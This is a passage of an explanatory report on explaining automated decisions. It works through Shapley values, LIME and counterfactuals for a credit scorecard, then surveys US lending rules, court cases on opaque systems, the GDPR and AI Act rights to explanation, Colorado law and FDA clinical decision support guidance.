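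The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%. Our applicant's risk is 20%, which is 16 percentage points higher than that of someone with neither problem. How much each feature contributes depends on which is added first. If the short time in the job comes first, it adds 2 points and the late payment adds 14. If the late payment comes first, it adds 4 points and the short time in the job adds 12.

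In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players in a game. His solution was to average what each player adds over every order in which they could join. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularised the same calculation for the features of a model, under the name SHAP. The Shapley value of feature i is

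φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. There are n features in all, and |S| of them are in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, there are two orders and each counts for half:

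time in job: ½ × (6 − 4) + ½ × (20 − 8) = 7

late payment: ½ × (8 − 4) + ½ × (20 − 6) = 9

The values add up to 16. On their own, the two problems would have added only 2 and 4 points. The other 10 come from the combination, and Shapley's method divides them equally. Shapley proved that his method is the only one that meets a short list of conditions. These include that the values always add up to the total, that a feature that never changes the output gets nothing, and that features that contribute equally get equal values.

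A lender that turned these values into a notice would list the late payment first and the job second. Neither the values nor the notice would show the applicant that the lender would have approved her with either problem alone, since 6% and 8% are both below the limit. That may be the most useful fact about her refusal.

The values also depend on the baseline. Suppose the lender compares her with its approved customers instead of with someone who has neither problem. Of these customers, 60% have neither problem, 30% have only a late payment and 10% have only a short time in the job. Compared with a customer who also has a late payment, she differs only in her job, which accounts for all 12 points of the difference. Compared with one who is also new in the job, the late payment accounts for all 14. Averaging over the approved customers gives

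time in job: 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.8

late payment: 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 14 = 6.8

The job is now the main reason. Both calculations are exact, so checking the arithmetic would not settle which reason the letter should list first. The same happens with the scorecard because, for a model that only adds up points, the Shapley values are the shortfalls in the earlier table with a minus sign.

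Exact calculation also takes much more computing as the number of features grows. Twenty features can form more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts designed for particular models, such as decision trees. Researchers have to test separately how well these methods describe real models.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2016, approximates the model from the start. The software invents many variations on the applicant, runs each through the model, and fits a simpler model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features. Variations that most resemble the applicant count more in the fit. The features with the largest weights become the explanation. Someone has to choose how much the variations can differ from the applicant. If every invented applicant has been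 in her job for between six and ten months, the scorecard gives them all 20 points for it, and LIME will find that time in the job makes no difference. With a wider range, time in the job might become the main reason.

### The smallest change that would have led to approval

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the applicant to get the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) proposed such explanations with European data protection law in mind, under which courts have since ruled on credit scores. To find one, a computer solves an optimisation problem:

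minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 170

Here x is the applicant's actual details, x′ is an altered version of them, f is the score and d measures the distance between the two versions. Wachter and colleagues combined the goal and the condition in a single expression:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this version, y′ is the output the applicant needs, and the computer raises λ until the output for the altered data is close enough to y′. To measure the distance, one can divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, then add up the results. Otherwise, a change of 30 percentage points would look far larger than a change of four years.

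The refused applicant needs 25 more points on the scorecard. Suppose the typical variation is three years for time in a job and for the age of the oldest account, one for late payments, and 20 percentage points for card use. She could have passed in any of these ways:

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| No late payment | 170 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1.00 |
| Five years in the job | 175 | 4⅓ ÷ 3 = 1.44 |
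| One year in the job and 30% of card limits in use | 180 | ⅓ ÷ 3 + 30 ÷ 20 = 1.61 |

The smallest change is to have made no late payment. Knowing this may help her check whether the record is right, but she can't undo a payment that really was late. If the lender restricts the search to things she can still change, the result will be five years in the job, which means waiting another four years and four months.

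That would be poor advice. In 18 months the late payment will be more than two years old and stop counting, and she will have been in the job for over two years, so she will have 185 points just by waiting. If she can afford to pay down her cards, she can reach 180 in four months. The calculation leaves this out because it keeps every other feature fixed while she waits, and because it measures distance by how people differ from one another, which doesn't reliably reflect the time or money a change takes.

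*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) groups counterfactuals with the reasons in adverse action notices, because both highlight particular features that mattered to a decision. It argues that such explanations are useful only under easily overlooked assumptions, including that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do and that the model will stay the same. If the lender replaces its scorecard next year, the applicant may pay down her cards to 30% and find that this is no longer enough.

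The law does not require lenders to offer counterfactuals, which tell applicants what change would have led to approval, and lenders have a reason not to offer them because applicants might game the score. Still, an applicant whose notice mentions only "length of employment" can't tell whether she needs one year or five.

### Reasons that do not make sense to the applicant

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) argues that even if a lender always sent the correct principal reasons, the applicant still might not be able to tell whether the refusal was justified. The paper distinguishes two properties of machine learning models that people often conflate when they call for explanations. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too complex for a person to follow, and nonintuitive if a person can follow the rules but can't see why they should predict the outcome.

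A lender's rule can be easy to understand even when its connection to credit is unclear. For example, a lender might refuse people with old cars. Nobody would have trouble following the rule, but many would wonder what an old car has to do with paying back a loan. Methods such as Shapley values address only inscrutability. They can identify the car's age as the reason for a refusal, but they don't show why it matters.

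According to Selbst and Barocas, people who are told a rule usually rely on intuition to judge whether it is acceptable. An applicant whose notice says that her income was too low can easily see how income relates to repayment, so she may accept the reason as a justification even though the lender has not given one. If the notice instead cites "age of automobile", she cannot see the connection, and the reason seems arbitrary.

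Intuition is an unreliable way to judge a factor, because a familiar factor may be standing in for something improper, such as race, and an odd one may predict repayment well. Lenders buy machine learning partly because it finds relationships that people would not have guessed, so a lender that kept only the intuitive factors would lose much of the benefit. An odd factor is a good reason to check the data for a mistake, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

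Selbst and Barocas conclude that understanding why a model has the rules it does requires an explanation of how people developed the model, as well as of the model itself. For the old car, this might include who decided to collect that information, what outcome they trained the model to predict and whether they tried leaving the car out. McDermid and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the weights in a model. An applicant would struggle to assess a record of the model's development, so it would be more useful to an examiner or a court.

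Knight (2024) doubts that current notices can achieve their purposes when lenders use a vast and changing set of factors, some with no intuitive link to creditworthiness. This seems right about educating applicants, since few people would buy a newer car to improve their credit. It is less clearly right about helping them correct mistakes, because an applicant who reads "age of automobile" can at least point out if the lender has recorded the wrong car.

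### The CFPB's circulars

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately, because the duty applies whatever technology a lender uses. A lender can't defend itself by saying that it doesn't understand its own methods, and it may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving accurate reasons.

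This is a legal version of the role account. The circular adds in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. The circular does not discuss baselines, so a lender could validate both of the Shapley calculations above and still have two different main reasons to choose from.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), first issued in September 2023, the CFPB told lenders that use AI not to rely on the checklist of common reasons on its sample forms when none of those reasons is the real one. For example, if an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably not be adequate.

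On May 12, 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. It gave three general reasons in its notice in the Federal Register (2025): it now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance, it is cutting back its enforcement, and it does not consider anyone's reliance on the old documents a reason to keep them. The CFPB did not claim that either circular misread the law, and it left open the possibility of reissuing some of the guidance.

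Most of the guidance in the circulars still applies, because it was largely based on rules that the CFPB did not withdraw. The Act still requires specific reasons. Under Regulation B, lenders still can't simply cite a low score, and its appendix still includes a warning against ticking the closest box on the form when it isn't the factor they used. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's explicit statement that an opaque model is no excuse, and its warning about post-hoc explanations. A court could reach the same conclusions from the regulation, but a lender can now argue the point without a circular against it.

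### Rules and enforcement in 2026

The CFPB revised Regulation B in April 2026, and the changes took effect on July 21. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists three core changes, none of which concerns adverse action notices. The most important removes liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that looks neutral unintentionally harms a protected group more than others. Lenders still cannot deliberately use a neutral factor as a proxy for race or sex.

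This reduces what an applicant can do with the reasons she receives. Suppose "age of automobile" excludes far more Black applicants than white ones. Before the change, a regulator could have asked the lender to justify the factor because of that disparity. Under the new rule, someone has to show what the lender intended, and a notice contains no evidence of that. The rule is being challenged in court, according to Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026), and Illinois has enacted its own disparate-impact standard for credit decisions.

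Regulators will also see fewer of the reasons. A 2023 rule would have made many lenders report why they refused credit to small businesses, but the version that the CFPB published in May 2026 drops this requirement, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* (2026). Each business can still learn why a lender refused it, but it will be harder for anyone to notice that a lender keeps giving one kind of business the same reason.

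Bank examiners are still interested in explanations. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examining their use of "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now use for AI. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes a scoring method that includes explainability, meaning whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough to meet duties such as adverse action notices. But the framework creates no new enforceable requirements, and it applies mainly to generative AI and systems that act on their own. Older guidance still covers the kind of model that produces a credit score.

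Colorado's new act on automated decisions, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, goes further than federal law by entitling refused applicants to see the personal data behind the decision and correct mistakes in it. They may also ask for a person to reconsider their case, where this is commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that lenders can use their federal notices to meet the act's disclosure requirements if those notices contain everything the state requires. However, a federal court has temporarily restricted enforcement of the act while a lawsuit continues.

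The CFPB has closed every open examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact, according to Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026). It also dismissed six credit-reporting cases in 2025, according to Goodwin's *Credit Reporting* (2026), although monthly complaints about credit reports had risen from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025. Other agencies and the states share some of the CFPB's powers, and applicants can sue lenders themselves under the ECOA. But an applicant has to suspect that the stated reason is false before she sues, and the letter may give her no sign that it is.

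## What courts and legislators require of automated decisions

Judges and officials had a duty to give reasons long before lenders did. A French law of August 1790 required every judgment to include its reasons. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires a federal agency that denies an application to give a brief statement of its grounds, and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights imposes a similar duty on the EU's administration. English courts have never recognised a general duty on officials to give reasons, but they require reasons when fairness demands it. In 1993 the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to tell Stephen Doody and other prisoners serving life sentences for murder the substance of the judges' advice about the minimum time they should serve, and give reasons if he departed from it.

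People need to know the reasons for a decision to appeal it. A Greek military court convicted an air force officer named Hadjianastassiou of disclosing secrets. He had five days to appeal, but he received the full judgment only after the deadline had passed. In 1992 the European Court of Human Rights found that this violated his right to a fair trial.

Reasons also give a court something to review. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on when it decided, so the agency's lawyers can't defend the decision on better grounds they think of later. Wick and Thompson's separate explainer, which builds its own argument for another program's conclusion, would fail this test however good the argument was.

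The duty to give reasons also restrains officials, much as Congress meant it to restrain lenders. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that giving a reason commits a person to apply it in similar cases, because a reason is more general than the case at hand. An official who refuses one food stall because the pavement is too narrow will have trouble approving another on the same pavement.

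Courts generally hold officials to the reasons they put on record, and do not require a full account of what went on in their minds. In 1941 the US Supreme Court said that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached a decision.

### Public bodies that could not explain their systems

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. It rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, treated its method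 as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how the program had weighed the information about him.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the questionnaire answers and public records that went into the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence and would have imposed it without COMPAS. But the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to explain the factors that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report that contains the scores must warn the judge that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether they rate minority offenders' risk too high.

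Being able to check the inputs helps a defendant less than the court suggested. Loomis could correct a wrong date, but he couldn't tell whether the date mattered or whether the program gave it a sensible weight. The court's limits on using the score also create a difficulty much like the one Baum and colleagues described for Herbert and his hiring software. A judge whose own reasons are sufficient doesn't need the score, and if the score decides a close case, his written reasons omit the deciding factor. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers.

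Teachers in Houston had more success in court. Their school district rated them with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS that estimates how much a teacher adds to pupils' test scores. The district used low ratings as grounds for ending contracts, but it did not check the teachers' scores and had no way to recalculate them. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, although he had much more access to the program than any teacher would. The district would not promptly correct a mistake it found in one teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis could change everyone else's.

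In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge ruled that teachers could go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them due process, since they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He rejected their argument that the ratings were too irrational to use at all. He also thought SAS, the company that produced the scores, was entitled to its trade secrets, and that if the secrecy prevented fair treatment, the remedy was for the district to give up the policy. The district settled that October, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores that nobody could independently verify.

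The third case concerned SyRI (System Risk Indication), a Dutch system that combined government records on matters such as taxes, benefits, housing and work to pick out people in a chosen neighbourhood who might be committing fraud. Nobody automatically lost a benefit because SyRI had flagged them, but an agency could then investigate them. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also did not notify the people SyRI flagged.

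In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But without access to the model and the indicators, it could not check whether the intrusion was justified, or whether a system aimed at poor neighbourhoods was discriminating against their residents. It declared that the legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

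| Case | What the system did | What the person could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | Supplied one factor in a prison sentence | The information that went into the score | Sentence upheld, with limits and warnings for future cases |
| Houston | Supplied grounds for ending a teacher's contract | Almost nothing about the calculation | Claim allowed to go to trial, then a settlement |
| SyRI | Picked people to investigate | Not even whether it had flagged her, unless she asked | Legislation struck down |

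One important difference between these cases is whether someone could still give reasons for the decision. The judge in Wisconsin had to justify Loomis's sentence in his own words, so the higher court could review his reasoning and largely ignore how the program worked. In Houston, nobody at the school district could say how a teacher's score was produced, so a teacher who asked would have got no answer from anyone with authority over her job. The seriousness of the outcome doesn't explain the results, since Loomis won the least even though he had the most at stake.

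The Dutch case depended more on the burden of proof. Under the Convention, a state that interferes with private life has to justify the interference, so the secrecy counted against the government. Loomis, by contrast, had to show that the judge had violated his rights, and the secrecy made that harder. If the Wisconsin court had required the state to prove that COMPAS was sound, the state would have had difficulty doing so without Northpointe's help.

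Two of the three courts treated the lack of an explanation mainly as a reason to stop using a system, and the third treated it as a reason to rely on the system less. None of them ordered anyone to publish an algorithm.

### The data protection rules

European data protection law applies to companies as well as public bodies. The idea that it should cover a computer's reasoning predates most machine learning. A 1978 French law gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when others used the results against them. A 1995 EU directive gave people a right to know the logic involved in automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018.

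The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. Five of its provisions bear on explanations:

| Provision | When it applies | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | When the controller collects data from the person | Notice of any automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and its likely consequences |
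| Article 14 | When the controller gets the data elsewhere | The same |
| Article 15 | When the person asks | The same, along with access to her data |
| Article 22 | When a decision is based solely on automated processing and affects her legally or in a similarly significant way | A ban with exceptions, and a right to contest permitted decisions |
| Recital 71 | As a guide to reading Article 22 | A list of safeguards that includes an explanation of the decision |

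Article 22 of the GDPR allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation, and although Recital 71 does, recitals are introductory statements of purpose and are not binding in themselves.

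In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the EU's new General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would effectively let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. Many computer scientists learned of the GDPR through this paper.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded that the regulation gave people only a limited "right to be informed". They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a specific decision. Articles 13 and 14 can only require the general kind, because a controller must provide the information when it collects the data, before it has made any decision. Article 15 uses the same words,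 including "envisaged consequences", which also refers to the future. Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation but is not binding. The European Parliament had proposed putting that right in the binding text, but the legislators left it out. Wachter and colleagues also pointed out that a company might escape Article 22, which covers only fully automated decisions, by giving a human a nominal part in the decision.

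In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) thought this reading too narrow. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, and must at least enable her to exercise her other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation could be separated. If an applicant has the lender's entire scorecard and her own data, she can work out her 145 points and see where she lost the rest. This argument is persuasive for a scorecard but much less so for a neural network, because a general description that she could follow would not let her calculate her own result.

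### SCHUFA and the question of who decides

The EU's highest court first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives its customers a score for how likely a person is to meet future payments. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

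In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even though the lender is a separate company and sends the refusal. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score is too low.

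The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. She could demand one from the bank, but the Court observed that a bank in this position generally does not have the information to give one.

The ruling is hard to reconcile with the view that duties to explain come with roles. The lender has the role and deals with the applicant, but the Court imposed the duty on a company that may never have dealt with her, because that company knew the reasons and its score effectively decided the outcome. United States credit law instead leaves the duty with the lender, who has to find out the reasons. The European approach puts the applicant in touch with whoever has the information, but it also removes some of the pressure on the lender to understand the scores it buys.

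Because the ruling treats this kind of scoring as an automated decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether a provision of German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons. It also didn't specify how heavily a lender can rely on a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly does, but a bank that treats the score as one of five considerations could argue that it doesn't.

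### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

In February 2025, the Court considered what the explanation must contain, in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator had refused CK the contract because the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. It had told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". CK then tried to enforce the ruling, but the city of Vienna decided that the company had already done enough.

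CK appealed to an administrative court in Vienna. The court noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet had sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. It appointed an expert to work out what she would need to know. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

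In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people in CK's position a genuine right to an explanation. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let someone give her point of view and contest the decision, which she can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore be concise and easy to understand, and must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result.

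The Court held that a company can't comply just by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. A system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed for lenders. It also held that if the assessment behind the refusal differed from the result the company had sent CK, the company had to explain the difference.

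The right to an explanation still applies when trade secrets are involved. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. There was no comparable procedure in Loomis. With one, a judge could at least have examined the COMPAS method in private.

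The ruling settles the main dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation of a specific decision. Goodman and Flaxman were correct that it does, though the Court found the right in Article 15 and used Recital 71 only to help interpret that article. The right applies only to automated decisions as Article 22 defines them, as Wachter and colleagues argued. *OQ v Land Hessen* made it harder to avoid that definition by adding a human at the end, but a decision by a loan officer who really weighs the case herself still falls outside it.

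The Court did not require Dun & Bradstreet to give CK everything on the expert's list, and it did not hold that she must be able to verify the explanation herself. This is a sensible rule for most people, who would learn little from a formula. But in CK's case, the suspicion was that the company had given her a clear explanation that did not match what it had done. An applicant in that position has to persuade an authority or a court to check whether the explanation is accurate, and CK had the advantage of already knowing that the phone company had refused her.

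Like an adverse action notice, the explanation covers only how the company reached its result, and the company need not justify it.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a second right to an explanation, which covers some decisions that the GDPR does not. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, writes in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it had called for this right and that explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively.

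The text, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 86*, applies to people subject to a decision that a deployer has based on a high-risk AI system's output. A deployer is a person or body that uses the system, such as a bank or an employer. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and they must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers systems listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts, but excludes listed systems that help run critical infrastructure.

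If she requests it, the deployer must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 applies even when a decision isn't solely automated, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR. If Herbert were hiring in the EU and turned April down after reading the system's ranking, she could ask his company what part the ranking had played and what the decision was based on. Of the European rules, this fits the role account best, because the duty falls on the organisation that made the decision, whether or not it built the system. However, it requires less information about the system, because the deployer has to describe the main elements of its own decision, which might be possible without knowing how the system weighed April's university.

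Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, takes this to mean that people can use Article 86 only when they cannot get an explanation under the GDPR. On this reading, OQ would rely on the GDPR against SCHUFA, while a borrower whose loan officer made the decision herself with some help from a model would rely on Article 86.

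The right's start date is less clear. Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, a copy of the provision from before the Act was amended, gives the date as August 2, 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. The EU cited late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up bodies to supervise compliance. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which will apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027. The rest of the Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that obligations the Omnibus doesn't specifically address keep their original dates.

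The right appears to have applied since August, but the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that until December 2027 no system is legally high-risk, so nobody can yet use Article 86 against it. An applicant could reply that the article refers to systems listed in Annex III, that the list already exists, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 by name. Her argument is reasonable, but relying on it before a court has ruled would be risky.

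The Omnibus did not change the GDPR. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an amended clause under which the AI Act leaves the data protection rules unaffected, apart from two provisions on the use of personal data. In a separate bill, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This change would make it easier for a lender to automate its decisions, but it would not by itself remove the right to an explanation under Article 15.

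### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first broad American law of this kind in May 2024. If a company used a high-risk AI system to make an adverse decision about someone's job, loan, housing or similar matter, the law would have required it to give that person the principal reasons, including how and how much the system had contributed. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026, while the law faced heavy criticism from industry and a challenge in federal court. According to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), the court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. On May 14, before the law could take effect, the governor signed a replacement. The state senate majority leader, who had sponsored the original law, told CBS News that it had been "pretty aggressive".

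The replacement law applies to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision, so a human's involvement doesn't automatically exclude it. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a company has 30 days after an adverse outcome to give the person a plain-language description of the technology's role, which resembles the first half of what Article 86 requires. The summary doesn't mention a duty to give the principal reasons for the decision, which was central to the 2024 law. The state's attorney general has until January 1, 2027, to adopt rules on what these disclosures must contain, and those rules may restore part of that duty.

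The act also requires developers of the technology to provide the companies that use it with documentation on its intended uses, its known limitations, the categories of data used to train it and how a human should review its output. This could help with the problem the Court of Justice saw in OQ's case, where the bank did not have the information an applicant would need. But a loan officer could not learn from a list of general limitations why the model had rated one applicant a poor risk.

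The new duties begin on January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The April order predates the new act and concerned the old one. Someone who receives a poor description can't sue under the new act itself and has to rely on the attorney general. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if correction is possible, before taking the company to court.

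## Whether explanations help clinicians decide

Lending and data protection laws provide for explanations to the people a decision affects. United States medical device law focuses more on the professional who receives a program's advice, and exempts some software from regulation if clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations. The MYCIN team likewise thought that physicians had to understand the advice they acted on, and the physicians it surveyed ranked explanation first among a program's abilities. If those physicians were right about what they needed, explanations should help clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice.

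### The independent-review rule

Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
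3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. Its purpose includes letting her review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Congress was willing to leave such software unregulated only if it advises a professional, so software that advises patients directly does not qualify, however well it explains its advice. This fits the view that reasons matter most to the people who are accountable for a decision.

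FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not binding, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions. It recommends that developers meet the fourth by listing the program's inputs and describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag any that are missing. The FDA expects this even if the software is complex or proprietary.

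One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics and says so on the label. The program still fails the fourth condition, because the physician can't tell which facts it took from the patient's record, whether the training cases resemble her patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A sepsis alarm fails because she is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, and considers it worse in emergencies.

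A program much like MYCIN might now go unregulated. Another of the examples is a program that recommends one particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, giving a single answer instead of a list of options made a program a device. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. MYCIN's advice on meningitis would probably still be too urgent to qualify.

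The FDA made these changes on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment, and reissued the guidance on January 29 with a minor correction. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), lawyers who advise device companies, compare the new guidance with the 2022 version. They thought the disclosures in the earlier version were virtually impossible to provide. The new version asks for a summary of the program's general approach, in as much detail as suits the user, and warns against giving too much information. They welcome the change but wonder whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since it will also now overlook some programs that calculate a patient's risk of disease.

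### Accuracy and reliance

A clinician who gets explanations may make more correct diagnoses without becoming any better at judging advice. Suppose a program tells a physician whether a patient has pneumonia. With only two possible answers, she is right whenever she accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice:

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − w)

Here r is the share of the advice that is right, a is the share of right advice she accepts, and w is the share of wrong advice she accepts. A useful explanation would raise a or lower w. But an explanation might simply make all advice more persuasive. If it raises a from 80% to 90% and w from 40% to 50%, the results depend on how good the program is:

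| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 80% | 76% | 82% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 30% | 66% | 62% |

In the second row, explanations improve her accuracy by six points even though she misses more of the program's mistakes. A study can detect those extra misses only if it includes wrong advice and reports separately how people responded to it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct advice, as in the first row. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with the program improves their accuracy.

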